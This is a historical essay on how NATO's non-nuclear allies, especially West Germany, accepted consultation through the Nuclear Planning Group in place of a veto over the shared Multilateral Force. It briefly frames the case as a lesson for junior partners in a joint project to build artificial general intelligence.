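# Whether consultation without a veto satisfied NATO's junior nuclear allies

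## What the allies were offered in place of a shared nuclear fleet

Throughout the Cold War, NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The United States stored many of these weapons in Europe, and the armed forces of several allies trained to deliver them. Britain and France also built their own nuclear weapons. The other members, the junior allies, depended on the United States for their nuclear defence, and from the 1950s on some of them wanted a say in how that defence would work.

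In the early 1960s Washington proposed a fleet of nuclear missile ships that several allies would own together and that any one of them could have kept from firing. It let the plan drop in the mid-1960s. The allies instead got the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), a committee that still exists sixty years later, where their defence ministers could learn about American nuclear policy and argue over it. This gave them consultation, meaning a right to be informed and heard before a decision, but no veto over it.

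Governments considering a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work, may be able to learn from this case. One or two states would probably lead such a project, and the minor partners would have to decide whether consultation without a veto was enough for them.

### Why the junior allies wanted a say

Washington could harm an ally either by using its nuclear weapons without asking or by not using them at all.

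The first fear came from geography. Some allies hosted the bases from which the weapons would be launched, and could expect Soviet retaliation there. Others lay where NATO would have to use the weapons against an invading army. West Germany was in both positions. Hughes (1966), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged in a secret paper, *The Special Committee*, that an exchange of tactical weapons (shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield) would devastate Germany, and that Bonn nevertheless had very little say in when and where the alliance would use them. This kind of unease predated the German case. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely on a capacity to retaliate instantly at places "of our own choosing". Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, wondered whether "our" included the allies,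 and proposed the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO meant to decide on nuclear use, recounts the episode and takes its title from a later variant of Pearson's slogan.

The second fear grew from the late 1950s, as the Soviet Union was gaining the ability to answer an American strike by hitting American cities. Europeans could not help asking, Hughes wrote, whether a president would risk that for their sake, and repeated American assurances had not settled the matter. The strategy of flexible response, under which NATO would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces for as long as it could, made the doubt worse. Washington meant the strategy to strengthen deterrence, but many Europeans took it as a sign that the Americans had grown more reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all.

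A veto helps with only one of these fears. An ally that could forbid a launch from its own territory would be safer from a war it had not chosen. But if every ally could forbid a launch, or if the Americans could forbid the use of all other nuclear weapons in the alliance, Moscow might conclude that nobody would fire, and the deterrent would lose its force. *No Annihilation Without Representation* therefore describes a veto as both good and bad from the European point of view. The Americans objected because they wanted to keep their freedom to decide, and would not let any of fifteen members block a launch. A power to initiate, meaning to have the weapons used without another state's consent, would have remedied the second fear, but no junior ally ever obtained it.

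Ministers from five countries discussed both fears in February 1966, when they met in Washington in a working group that preceded the NPG. According to Hughes, the non-nuclear members asked for assurances that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear reaction, that nobody would start nuclear strikes too early, least of all from their own territory, and that all members would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible.

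Two further motives had less to do with survival. One was the allies' lack of information about the weapons in NATO's own war plans, since Washington released little during the 1950s. *A Nuclear Education* (Sayle 2020) describes how American officials gradually came to see this as a source of tension in the alliance. The other was status. A role in nuclear affairs would have brought West Germany closer to the rank of the United States, Britain and France, and Hughes thought the wish for this mattered in Bonn, although German officials seldom expressed it.

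The generalisation that the allies wanted a share in nuclear control fits West Germany best. In Hughes's judgment, West Germany was the only ally still actively seeking a wider nuclear role by 1966, since Britain and France had satisfied their nuclear ambitions with national forces. Italy mainly wanted to belong to whatever important body NATO set up. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes some reluctance in Denmark to be involved. In the mid-1950s, members of the Danish government worried that if Denmark was known to have influence over nuclear decisions, the public would press it strongly to say no.

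### The fleet that was never built

To meet these wishes, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF). President John F. Kennedy committed himself to the idea in a speech in Ottawa in May 1961, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*, and the American ambassador to NATO presented the terms to the allies in June 1962. The U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* described a seaborne force of medium-range missiles that the participants would own, finance, control and man together. Each crew would come from at least three nations, with none predominant. The force should have no more than about 200 missiles at first, and the ambassador was to say openly that the alliance did not urgently need them for military reasons, though they might be important politically. By March 1963 the plan was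 to put about 200 Polaris missiles, an American type designed for submarines, on surface vessels that would probably be redesigned cargo ships, according to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. Time's *world multibafflement* put the fleet at 25 ships, which would mean eight missiles each, and reported that Washington had offered each partner a veto over their use. The United States would have kept a veto too, so a participant could have blocked a launch but could not have forced one.

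President Lyndon Johnson in effect shelved the fleet on 17 December 1964, when he told his officials, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), not to press any ally for a binding agreement. In December 1966, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG).

### The Nuclear Planning Group

The new body began as a proposal by Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense. On 31 May 1965 he suggested to his NATO colleagues that four or five defence ministers study how the allies could take a larger part in planning for nuclear use, including the use of American strategic forces, and how governments could consult each other in a crisis. American officials presented this as an addition to the fleet, not a substitute. So many governments wanted to join that the committee opened with ten members, and the detailed nuclear discussions moved to a working group of five: the United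 States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. The Dutch minister had orders to insist on a seat for a smaller country, by which his government meant the Netherlands. Hughes reported that the ministers settled the dispute by drawing lots for the fifth seat, which went to Turkey.

At the committee's first meeting, in November 1965, McNamara gave the allies a detailed account of the nuclear stockpiles in Europe, broken down by weapon type, country, and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them. This was something tangible for governments that had long complained of being told too little. An editorial note to the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* records that by April 1966 Johnson's senior advisers agreed that American policy should concentrate on nuclear consultation. They included George Ball, under whose leadership the State Department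 had been the fleet's strongest advocate in Washington.

NATO's defence ministers approved the committee's recommendations on 14 December 1966, according to the communiqué reprinted in Hansard (1966), the record of the British parliament. They created two bodies, the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee and the NPG. The committee was open to every member of the alliance and met once a year to approve proposals. The NPG did the detailed work and had seven seats. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany held four of them permanently, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, and the other three rotated each year among the remaining eligible countries, starting with Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey. The rotation lasted until 1979, so some junior allies spent years without a seat.

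It was responsible for peacetime policy on what weapons the alliance needed, what plans to make for them, and how governments would consult if war threatened. Allies would not use it to decide in wartime whether to fire.

The NPG first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. The communiqué (NATO, 1967) lists four main discussions. McNamara led one on strategic forces and missile defence, and the British minister, Denis Healey, led one on tactical weapons. The Turkish minister led the discussion of atomic demolition munitions, explosive charges that troops would set off on or under the ground to block an advance. The German minister led the one on the role of host nations, the countries where American weapons were stored. The ministers found the existing forces adequate, commissioned several studies, and noted that the NPG gave governments a chance to exert "direct influence" on nuclear planning.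 They did not vote on a target or a launch, but junior allies led two of the four discussions, both on subjects that affected their own territory.

### American custody and the dual key

The allies also kept the dual key, an arrangement they already had for nuclear weapons that their own forces would deliver. American policy was to deploy the nuclear weapons in NATO's plans "under U.S. custody", according to a late 1960 commitment quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 468th Meeting of the National Security Council*. Custody meant that American personnel guarded the warheads, including those for allied forces, while the ally held and operated the launcher or aircraft. To fire the weapon, the United States had to release the warhead and the ally had to use its launcher, so either could prevent the shot by doing nothing.

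The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that collects declassified documents, explains that in February 1958 Britain accepted a dual-key arrangement for American Thor missiles on its territory, designed to prevent either government from acting alone. West Germany had dual-key control over tactical weapons well before the Nuclear Planning Group existed. The dual key therefore did not compensate for the loss of the fleet. An ally that gave up its hopes for the Multilateral Force kept the dual key it already had and gained a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group.

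In the late 1950s Washington planned storage sites in ten European countries for nuclear weapons including artillery rockets, air-defence missiles, naval depth charges and bombs. Sayle notes that Norway, Denmark and France did not take them in the end, which left West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy, Greece, Turkey and Britain. The dual key did not cover every weapon on these sites. American units in Europe also had nuclear weapons with American launchers and crews, and the host nation had no key to these. Any say it had over them depended on separate understandings with Washington.

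### The exchange, and the claim that it was enough

The junior allies gave up a possible veto over the fleet's some 200 missiles. In return, they received a voice in policy on the American stockpile in Europe, which is usually put at more than 7,000 weapons by the late 1960s, or about 35 times the number of missiles in the fleet.

The ratio makes the bargain look a little better than it was, because consultation, unlike a veto, binds nobody. But the veto would have applied only to the ships. When American and British ministers discussed a related scheme for a jointly manned wing of Minuteman intercontinental missiles based in the United States, the British foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, pointed out that one such wing could not control the rest of the American force. The same was true of the fleet, since an ally could have stopped all 25 ships from firing while the United States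 fought a nuclear war with its other weapons, perhaps on that ally's territory.

In the same talks, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, Healey remarked that those who insisted on having the weapons in Europe were generally looking to the day when the United States would give up its veto. The MLF attracted them as a first step towards a European force that could fire without American consent. They lost that prospect when the fleet was abandoned, and no committee could offer it.

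Some American officials thought even before the NPG was founded that a committee would do. Hughes put the question directly in September 1966 and concluded that a permanent planning body "may well suffice" to meet what remained of Germany's wish for security and prestige, provided it kept up its momentum. This was a forecast by an official of the government that preferred the answer. With hindsight it can be turned into an argument from the historical record:

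1. The junior allies wanted a share in the control of the nuclear weapons on which their defence depended.
2. They got consultation through the NPG, and kept the dual key over weapons that their own forces would deliver.
3. They then stopped asking for more.
4. Therefore consultation sufficed.

The fourth line follows from the other three only if an ally that stops asking is satisfied. It may instead have stopped because it concluded that the answer would always be no, or because it had no one else to protect it.

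## How much each arrangement let an ally influence or stop

Whether consultation was enough depends on what it let an ally do compared with a veto or a power to initiate. Politicians at the time knew that the right to be heard did not include the right to refuse.

In May 1962 a British MP asked whether "consultation as far as it is possible" was the same as a joint decision by two governments. The defence minister replied that he had been speaking of nuclear weapons in general, and that joint decision applied to a special agreement between London and Washington (Hansard, 1962).

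The junior allies' arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What it covered | Consultation | Veto | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Planning Group | Policy and plans in peacetime | Yes | No | No |
| Athens Guidelines | Use of nuclear weapons in war | Yes, if time and circumstances permit | No | No |
| Dual key | American warheads on the ally's own launchers or aircraft | Not by itself | Yes | No |
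| Multilateral Force (never built) | About 200 missiles on the fleet's ships | Implied by the veto | Yes | No |

The NPG dealt only with peacetime, so an ally's right to be heard in a war rested mainly on the Athens Guidelines, which NATO ministers adopted in 1962.

### The Athens Guidelines

In NATO's first years its members hardly discussed who would authorise nuclear use. In April 1954 Dulles told the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, that Washington would consult its allies, but that the methods of consultation must not "stand in the way of our security". Later that year, senior officers drafting NATO's new strategy approved a text under which a general alert would fully authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The final document left out every reference to that authority, so NATO still had not settled who would authorise nuclear use.

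By 1960 even senior officers disagreed about who had to approve the use of nuclear weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation* reports that General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's highest-ranking officer, believed SACEUR could not use nuclear warheads without the Council's unanimous approval, which would have given every member a veto. Others thought American commanders already had permission to fire if the enemy attacked them. In early 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, suggested weighting governments' votes differently or letting a small group of governments decide, but the United States accepted neither idea.

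What the ministers did agree on, in Athens that May, was how much consultation to expect in three situations:

- If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited".
- If it launched a large conventional attack, the ministers "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
- If it committed some lesser or more ambiguous aggression that conventional forces could not hold, and that still threatened the forces and territory under attack, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

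The commitment to consult was thus firmer for smaller wars. This makes some sense from an ally's point of view. After a Soviet nuclear strike there would have been little left to discuss, whereas in a border clash NATO would have been the side that turned the fighting nuclear. But a large conventional invasion would also have been fought on allied territory, and for that case the ministers recorded only an expectation.

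The United States and Britain also declared that they intended to consult the Council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permitted. During the Cuban missile crisis five months later, there was no consultation within NATO. Kennedy did not break the undertaking, because he ordered no nuclear strike, but the allies learned how little they might be told while nuclear war was possible.

The condition about time also applied in Europe. The American secretary of state, William Rogers (1969), attached it to the commitment to consult the Council on NATO's self-defence in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue*, a memorandum for President Richard Nixon. In 1985 a special committee reporting to the US Senate concluded that the longer wording, "time and circumstances permitting", did not make consultation mandatory, and that the chain of command did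 not require it before the release of nuclear weapons. This was an American interpretation of an American obligation, but a British government paper from 1983 also said that the allies' views would reach the nuclear powers if time permitted. In practice, the government that held the warheads would have judged whether there was time.

The European public heard little about any of this. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1962) mentions new procedures for exchanging information about nuclear weapons and a review of the circumstances in which the alliance might need them. It contains no veto and no commitment to consult before using the weapons.

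### How a request for nuclear weapons would have travelled

The ministers in Athens did not settle who would ask whom about using nuclear weapons. Two months later General Maxwell Taylor, soon to be the most senior American officer, told Kennedy that the president would release the weapons to SACEUR, who would then use them as the Council or the NATO governments directed. He added that nobody had officially defined how the Council would reach such a decision. During an exercise in 1966, someone asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, then SACEUR, what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons. He said he put them on the secretary general's desk, and the secretary general handled them after that.

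The procedure became somewhat clearer after 1967, when NATO adopted flexible response and had to plan for selective release, meaning permission to use a limited number of weapons. Combining the accounts in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, which date from 1975 to 1985, gives roughly this sequence:

1. A commander at the front who could not stop an attack with conventional forces asked SACEUR for nuclear weapons.
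2. SACEUR alerted the political authorities that a request might be coming. He then sent a formal warning, known as a "Whiskey" message, and finally the request itself, a "Romeo" message. In 1982 the serving SACEUR told the US Senate that he would send the request to NATO headquarters, to the defence ministers of all members and to the two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, at the same time.
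3. Governments instructed their ambassadors, who discussed the request in the Defence Planning Committee. This body had taken over the Council's role in nuclear use after France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966.
4. The secretary general passed the governments' views to the nuclear powers.
5. The nuclear power whose weapons SACEUR wanted made the decision, and informed him, the other governments and the committee.
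6. If the weapon was under a dual key, the ally's own forces then had to fire it.

The accounts differ slightly on how the request would reach governments. According to the British paper of 1983, it would go to all governments as well as to the Council, while according to the American report of 1985, it would reach governments through the Council or the committee. Meanwhile, the British prime minister would have been talking to the American president and the West German chancellor.

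An ally could influence the outcome while governments were still forming and sending their views. The allies agreed in 1968 to give "special weight" to the views of countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, countries that supplied the warheads, and countries that supplied or manned the means of delivery, but they never turned this weight into a number of votes. Later that year, all the NPG governments except the United States, which declined to answer the secretary general's questionnaire on the subject, broadly agreed that the nuclear power would decide and that consultation did not have to end in unanimity. According to the National Security Archive, the American ambassador, Harlan Cleveland, responded in January 1969 that advice was welcome but the final decision belonged to the nuclear powers. Donald Rumsfeld, one of his successors, went further in 1974, telling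 the allies that consultation did not aim to produce a collective view and that trying to form one could get in the way.

Washington also had ways to discuss a request before the other allies heard of it. SACEUR was an American general who commanded the American forces in Europe as well as NATO's, and in 1969 American officials considered letting him sound out Washington informally without notifying the allies. They also saw no duty to consult NATO even about a formal request until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it. On that reading, an ally that opposed the strike would be consulted only after Washington had begun to favour it. An ally that wanted the strike might be worse off, because if Washington was inclined to refuse, there would be no consultation in which the ally could argue for its own defence. The practice SACEUR described in 1982, sending his request to everyone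 at once, would have removed much of this problem, provided he made the request formally.

Rogers told Nixon that most NPG members were pressing for detailed consultation procedures, partly to guarantee small countries a voice and to let governments show progress to their parliaments and publics. He was reluctant to agree because, if the United States bound itself to consult in the Council, a communications failure during a crisis might prevent it from doing so in time, even if it could reach the governments by other means. But he recognised that continued reluctance might look like unwillingness to share vital decisions.

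### What the exercises revealed

NATO rehearsed the procedure in its command exercises. In WINTEX-75, SACEUR and his counterpart for the Atlantic sent the Defence Planning Committee a few warnings and requests. The Military Committee gave its opinion, the ambassadors discussed each message, and the secretary general forwarded their views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet reviewed the messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador. Formally, the allies were following the guidelines.

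However, the messages were slow, and American officials worried about how long warnings and requests took to reach the committee and the capitals. These delays left allied governments less time to consider each message. Because the allies had a right to be heard only if time permitted, slow communications could deprive them of that right without anyone breaking a promise.

Better equipment would have solved only part of the problem. Rogers had explained that using nuclear weapons early might limit the loss of territory and avoid a larger strike later, but that the consequences of first use were so serious that leaders needed considerable time to decide. NATO could not estimate how long they would take.

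The exercises could not provide an estimate either, because too few of the real decision-makers took part. After WINTEX-75, the West German ambassador complained that his country had sent senior people and others had not, which made him doubt the exercise's value. An American assessment of WINTEX-77 found too little political play compared with military play. Participants tended to skip the difficult procedures that fifteen nations would have to follow to go to war together. The political authorities did not take part in Able Archer 83.

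It is hard to say how far this biased the results. Officials standing in for ministers might have been slower because they lacked authority. But they had no voters or parliaments to answer to and knew that nobody would die, so real governments might well have argued for longer. One participant in a 1968 exercise noticed a distortion in the opposite direction: staff officers worked to make the military situation in their requests sound desperate enough for their leaders to say yes. An ally's influence also depended on this information, because a distant government could hardly check the commander's description of the battlefield before giving its view.

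### Three weapons and what Bonn could do about them

West Germany had more say over some nuclear weapons than others. This would have mattered if an army from the East had crossed its border and SACEUR had wanted to use one nuclear weapon despite objections from the government in Bonn.

In the first example, the weapon is a missile with a German crew and an American warhead. Bonn's view carries special weight because German soldiers would launch the missile from German soil. If the president releases the warhead over Bonn's objection, the dual key still gives Bonn a veto, since it can order the crew not to fire.

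This veto was less secure than it appears, since the crew also took orders from SACEUR. European officials worried that their troops might obey him before their own governments had agreed. In 1967 Bonn proposed that German forces under SACEUR should need its confirmation for any selective use, which suggests that it did not think possessing the launcher was enough. The National Security Archive notes that by 1962 agreements gave some host governments a veto, but that SACEUR had the effective power to use the weapons in an emergency. Even if a crew obeyed its own government, it could only keep its own missile on the ground, and Washington could attack the same target with an American weapon.

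With an American gun firing nuclear shells from German soil instead of the missile, Bonn had nothing to withhold, because the crew was American too. Bonn would be heard because the shell would be fired from its territory and because, from September 1968, the United States was committed by an exchange of letters to consult it about selective use of such weapons. But it could not stop the president if he still decided to fire.

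In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group, wrote that West Germany claimed an "effective veto" over firing nuclear weapons from or onto its territory. The declassified documents do not support a formal veto, since Bonn had asked for one in 1967 and received a promise of consultation. The federation may have meant a practical veto. The 1985 report to the US Senate used a similar phrase for the American cruise missiles then arriving in Europe, which were supposed to leave their bases before firing and would need help from the host nation's authorities to do so. A gun already in the field would have needed much less help. An American president might also have hesitated to use nuclear weapons against the wishes of the country he was defending, but the decision would have been his.

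West Germany had the least influence over missiles on American submarines. The United States committed some of these submarines to NATO in 1962, but Bonn supplied neither the territory nor the crew. Its view would carry special weight only if the missile was going to land in West Germany. Otherwise Bonn depended on the general undertaking to consult the alliance if time permitted, and in an all-out nuclear war there probably would not be time.

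Even Britain, which gave the submarines a base in Scotland, got little more. In 1960 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that launches within 100 miles of British territory should require a joint decision. President Dwight Eisenhower found this impractical. According to the National Security Archive, he accepted that launches needed British consent only within British territorial waters, and promised to take every possible step to consult Britain about launches elsewhere.

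If NATO had built the Multilateral Force and West Germany had joined it, Bonn could have blocked launches from the fleet's own ships. It otherwise had no formal right of refusal over weapons based outside Germany. But Washington could have fired the same type of missile, a Polaris, from a submarine instead, and Bonn would still have had no assured say over that. Bonn's say over the German missile and the American gun would not have changed either. It could have held back the missile but would only have been consulted about the gun.

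### Why a veto cut both ways

A veto over every weapon would have closed these gaps. But the other members would have wanted the same right, and they could have used it to block help the ally wanted when it was under attack.

If a nuclear strike had required the consent of all fifteen NATO members, and each had independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous consent would have been 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real governments would have influenced one another and faced the same invasion. But the Soviet Union could have blocked a strike by persuading or frightening just one government into refusing.

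A veto might have delayed or blocked the use of nuclear weapons even if no ally refused. In the late 1960s Canadian and British representatives suggested that the Council should be able to veto the use of nuclear weapons after the president had released them. American officials objected that an enemy could slow or paralyse the decision by destroying a single channel of consultation. The objection suited Washington, but it is hard to dismiss. A veto is only useful for deterrence if the enemy expects its holders to be reachable and not to use it.

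A veto can only block the use of nuclear weapons, so it also does not help an ally that wants them used when Washington does not. Rogers reported that the Europeans thought deterrence required the threat of early nuclear use, whereas the Americans emphasised the danger of using nuclear weapons at all. Some allies wanted a procedure that would let commanders use atomic demolition munitions early in an invasion, but the United States refused to give commanders that authority in advance.

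In a 1963 memorandum, the nuclear strategist Klaus Knorr proposed how NATO might control a medium-range missile force. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, all fifteen members would make decisions by consensus in peacetime. In wartime, only five members, including the United States and Britain, would decide on nuclear use, by majority vote.

With five voters, three make a majority. If West Germany were under attack and voted to fire, and two other non-nuclear members supported it, the missiles would be fired even if both nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, voted no. Three junior allies acting together could therefore have initiated a launch, which would have answered the fear that Washington would hold back.

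The same rule could have worked against them. Majority voting avoids the problem of many vetoes by giving no country a veto, including the one that might be the battlefield. If West Germany voted no, and the United States, Britain and one other member voted yes, the alliance could have used nuclear weapons on German territory against Germany's wishes. An ally outside the group of five would have had no vote.

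The scheme also depended on the United States accepting a nuclear war that it had just voted against, with its own cities among the likely targets of retaliation. *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls the scheme scarcely credible. I think this is right, and it would have weakened the deterrent as well as the diplomacy, because the vote would not have frightened Soviet leaders if they expected Washington to ignore a result it had lost.

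General Lauris Norstad, who had recently retired as SACEUR, suggested a variant in which the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and possibly two other countries in rotation would decide by majority. A member that lost the vote could withhold all its nuclear forces except those it had already committed to NATO. This is more plausible, since it would have left Washington in control of most of its arsenal. For the same reason, it would have done less for the allies. A majority could have used the weapons committed to NATO but could not have made the United States use the rest.

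West German officials expected that a late decision to use nuclear weapons would spread destruction deep into Germany, so if NATO was going to use them, they preferred it to decide quickly. Long discussions among fifteen governments would have prevented that, and several fingers on the "safety catch", as the officials put it, would have made deterrence less credible. They therefore saw some advantage in leaving the decision to Washington, and concentrated on making sure it would hear their views before deciding.

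## Whether West Germany was satisfied or lacked a better choice

West Germany kept asking for more after it joined the NPG. Seven months after the group first met, Bonn asked for a veto over the limited use of any nuclear weapon based on its soil, and for about three years it held out against a treaty that would confirm it as a country without nuclear weapons. The argument that consultation sufficed depends on the allies having stopped asking for more once they had it, which was untrue of the most important junior ally until the end of the 1960s. Bonn's demands shrank afterwards, which may have been because it was satisfied or because it lacked a better choice.

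### How to tell satisfaction from resignation

A government may prefer consultation, in which case it would keep it even if Washington offered a veto or a share in a fleet. It may accept consultation as enough because it would like more but does not think the gain justifies the concessions required. Or it may submit to consultation because nobody will provide more, even though it wants more and would make concessions to get it.

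From the outside these attitudes look much alike, because in each case the government attends the meetings and signs the communiqué. Four signs help to separate them:

| Sign | Prefers consultation | Accepts it as enough | Submits to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Officials argue against having more | Officials call the arrangement adequate, with reservations | Officials complain of pressure |
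| New demands | None, or only for smoother procedures | Improvements within the arrangement | A different arrangement |
| Hedging towards a weapon of its own | None | Keeps options open where this costs little | Works towards a weapon, or fights for the right to one |
| Conduct when alternatives improve | Declines them | Looks at them and mostly stays | Takes them |

Officials' messages to their own ministry are better evidence of whether West Germany was satisfied than their statements to the Americans, whom they had reasons to please or to press. The country's technical capacity proves little about what its leaders wanted. The National Security Archive quotes a 1966 American intelligence estimate that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon within two years, but that estimate covered only what German industry could do. The most telling evidence would be how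 Bonn behaved when its alternatives improved, but this is also the hardest to observe because a better alternative has to appear first.

### The last requests for a shared force

Even after Johnson shelved the Multilateral Force, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard's government kept asking for it, or at least for the right to have something like it later. By then Washington and Moscow were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire any and nuclear states would promise not to hand theirs over. The treaty's wording would determine whether West Germany could still own part of a nuclear fleet.

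Until the autumn of 1966 the Americans took Bonn's side. Moser (1967) reviewed the record for the American arms control agency in *Consultations with the FRG* (West Germany), after German criticism of the treaty. In 1965 American officials discouraged Britain from proposing a draft that would have outlawed the fleet, and Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, assured Erhard that the fleet was compatible with a treaty. Early in 1966 Washington prepared amendments to its own draft. According to the chronology the National Security Archive published with the review, Erhard doubted whether they left room for a "European option", a nuclear force that a future united Europe might have. He wrote to Johnson on 25 February, received a reassurance, asked for further clarification, and had received a second reassurance by 26 March.

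The German demand weakened that summer. On 2 July 1966 William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, told two German ministers in Bonn that Congress was very unlikely to change the law against transferring American nuclear weapons. He added, as his personal view, that it made no sense to hold out for a "hardware solution", the officials' term for shared weapons rather than shared discussion. The defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, hinted that Bonn might give up on a hardware solution. Three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that he supported the treaty but that the option of a fleet must stay open.

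The West German government was either divided or bargaining. Von Hassel's hint came in a conversation about how unobtainable the fleet had become, so it looks more like submission than a preference for committees. Erhard was keeping open an option he had no realistic prospect of using.

Erhard was also losing his hold on office. In September 1966 he went to Washington needing a success, chiefly over "offset" payments, which helped cover the cost of stationing American troops in West Germany. He did not get one, and the State Department dates his fall to October. On 18 October Rusk decided to show the Soviets a new treaty text that ruled out the fleet before he showed it to the Germans, because he saw no use in stirring up the allies until he knew that Moscow was serious. He did have his ambassador tell NATO that the United States would neither transfer nuclear weapons nor give up control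 of them, which he thought would forewarn Bonn. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister in the next German government, received the wording on 20 December.

While NATO was setting up the Nuclear Planning Group, Washington decided the future of the fleet with Moscow first. The evidence suggests that Erhard's government, at least, accepted consultation because it lacked a better choice. It had asked for a different arrangement until the end, and failed to get it because the Americans changed their minds.

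Bonn wanted more than it had in nuclear matters, but it valued what it had enough to defend it against the Americans. Throughout the 1960s the Pentagon pressed West Germany to move its F-104G Starfighters from nuclear to conventional missions, and McNamara pressed hardest in July 1966. *The Persistent Legacy* (Lutsch 2015), which draws on German and American archives, finds that German officials saw this as an attempt to remove part of their nuclear role, perhaps so that the Americans could keep a nuclear war within a limited area. They resisted, and a compromise kept the squadrons mainly nuclear for the time being.

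### What Bonn asked for once it had a seat

No ally had more at stake in the role of host nations than West Germany, and its minister led the discussion of that subject at the NPG's first meeting in April 1967. The United States was free to use the American weapons stored in West Germany as it saw fit, and McNamara had told NATO in late 1964 that they had more than 5,000 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

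In November 1967, according to the National Security Archive, Bonn proposed to the American Defense Department a formal arrangement under which Washington would need German consent for any selective use of nuclear weapons based in West Germany. This amounted to a veto, which discussion in the NPG could not have provided. Bonn was asking to change the terms of consultation only seven months after it had begun taking part in the group.

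The two sides had finished most of the negotiation by March 1968. That September, Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, Erhard's successor, exchanged letters. The United States promised to consult Bonn before any selective use of nuclear weapons on German soil, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for consulting in a crisis. The letters gave Bonn no say over general release, the decision to fight an all-out nuclear war.

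This is how the National Security Archive summarised the arrangement in 2005, when some of the papers were still classified. Lutsch cites Johnson's letter itself, dated 9 September, and finds a larger concession in it. Johnson granted that he would not order the selective release of nuclear weapons for use by German forces if the chancellor objected. For those weapons Bonn now had a veto. The two accounts can both be right, because one describes the rule for all weapons in West Germany and the other a stricter rule for those that Germans would have fired:

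- For weapons that German forces would deliver, the chancellor could block selective use.
- For weapons on German soil that American forces would deliver, he had a right to be consulted about selective use.
- In a general release, he had no say over either.

The concession also affects when West Germany can be said to have had a dual key. Lutsch cites a German diplomatic telegram of May 1960 for the view that, if SACEUR ordered German units to fire American weapons, the government would have neither the right nor the means to stop them. He thinks the term "dual key" fits the German case only from 1968. Even then, he adds, Bonn had no formal veto over American weapons as such, citing remarks on the subject that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt made to President Gerald Ford in July 1975.

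Bonn had asked for a veto over all nuclear weapons in the country and, ten months later, had one over those that its own forces would deliver. This is fairly good evidence that a junior ally could use its position to improve its terms. It is weaker evidence that Bonn was satisfied, since it had also wanted a veto over the rest. But neither Lutsch nor the National Security Archive records a later German request for that wider veto, and the agreement stayed in force through changes of government on both sides.

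German officials could not easily judge how good their terms were, which made them easier to satisfy. Britain had confidential written understandings with Washington that went further, including a joint decision on the use of American bases in Britain. The British government could mention the joint decision in parliament, but the Americans kept the written understandings secret, partly because they did not want other allies to ask for the same. In 1953 Dulles and Eisenhower saw "no point in whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". The Americans treated the German letters just as carefully. Neither the British nor the Germans knew that the other had such an understanding until late 1969, when Schmidt, then defence minister, told his British colleague Denis Healey about the German one. American officials were dismayed, and the Germans said they regretted the disclosure.

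NATO's procedures also recognized Bonn's claim. Under the "special weight" formula of 1968, West Germany qualified both for its territory and as an owner of launchers and aircraft, so it ranked above an ally such as Denmark, which had no nuclear weapons on its soil. But the United States also qualified, and it made the decision. When the European and Canadian members of the NPG proposed a firmer mechanism for consultation in late 1968, Ambassador Cleveland replied that consultation was "Presidential business", though he conceded that the views with special weight should reach the nuclear power quickly. The formula improved Bonn's chances of being heard but did not define how far the United States had to take its views into account.

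### What the Germans learned and helped to write

Bonn got more out of the NPG when it helped draft policy. After two years of studies, the ministers met in Bonn on 11 October 1968 and invited Britain and West Germany to draft political guidelines for NATO's first tactical use of nuclear weapons. Washington, which had been urging careful study before anyone adopted a policy, asked the two governments to keep in touch with it. By January 1969, according to Rogers, the British and the Germans disagreed on only two points: whether the guidelines should deal with giving commanders authority in advance, and whether they should limit the weapons' explosive power, and hence the fallout, according to where NATO would use them. The second point mattered to West Germany because many of those weapons would have exploded on its territory.

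A study by West Germany and the United States followed in 1970. It set out the role nuclear strike aircraft and missiles in Europe should play, and the ministers adopted it in October. According to Lutsch, it led to the later guidelines that confirmed a role for non-nuclear allies in SACEUR's strike plan. The Germans, who had fought in 1966 to keep that role for their Starfighters, had now helped write it into alliance policy. Schmidt told Brandt that the study's concept would also let NATO make the fullest use of nuclear strike aircraft while a war was still conventional.

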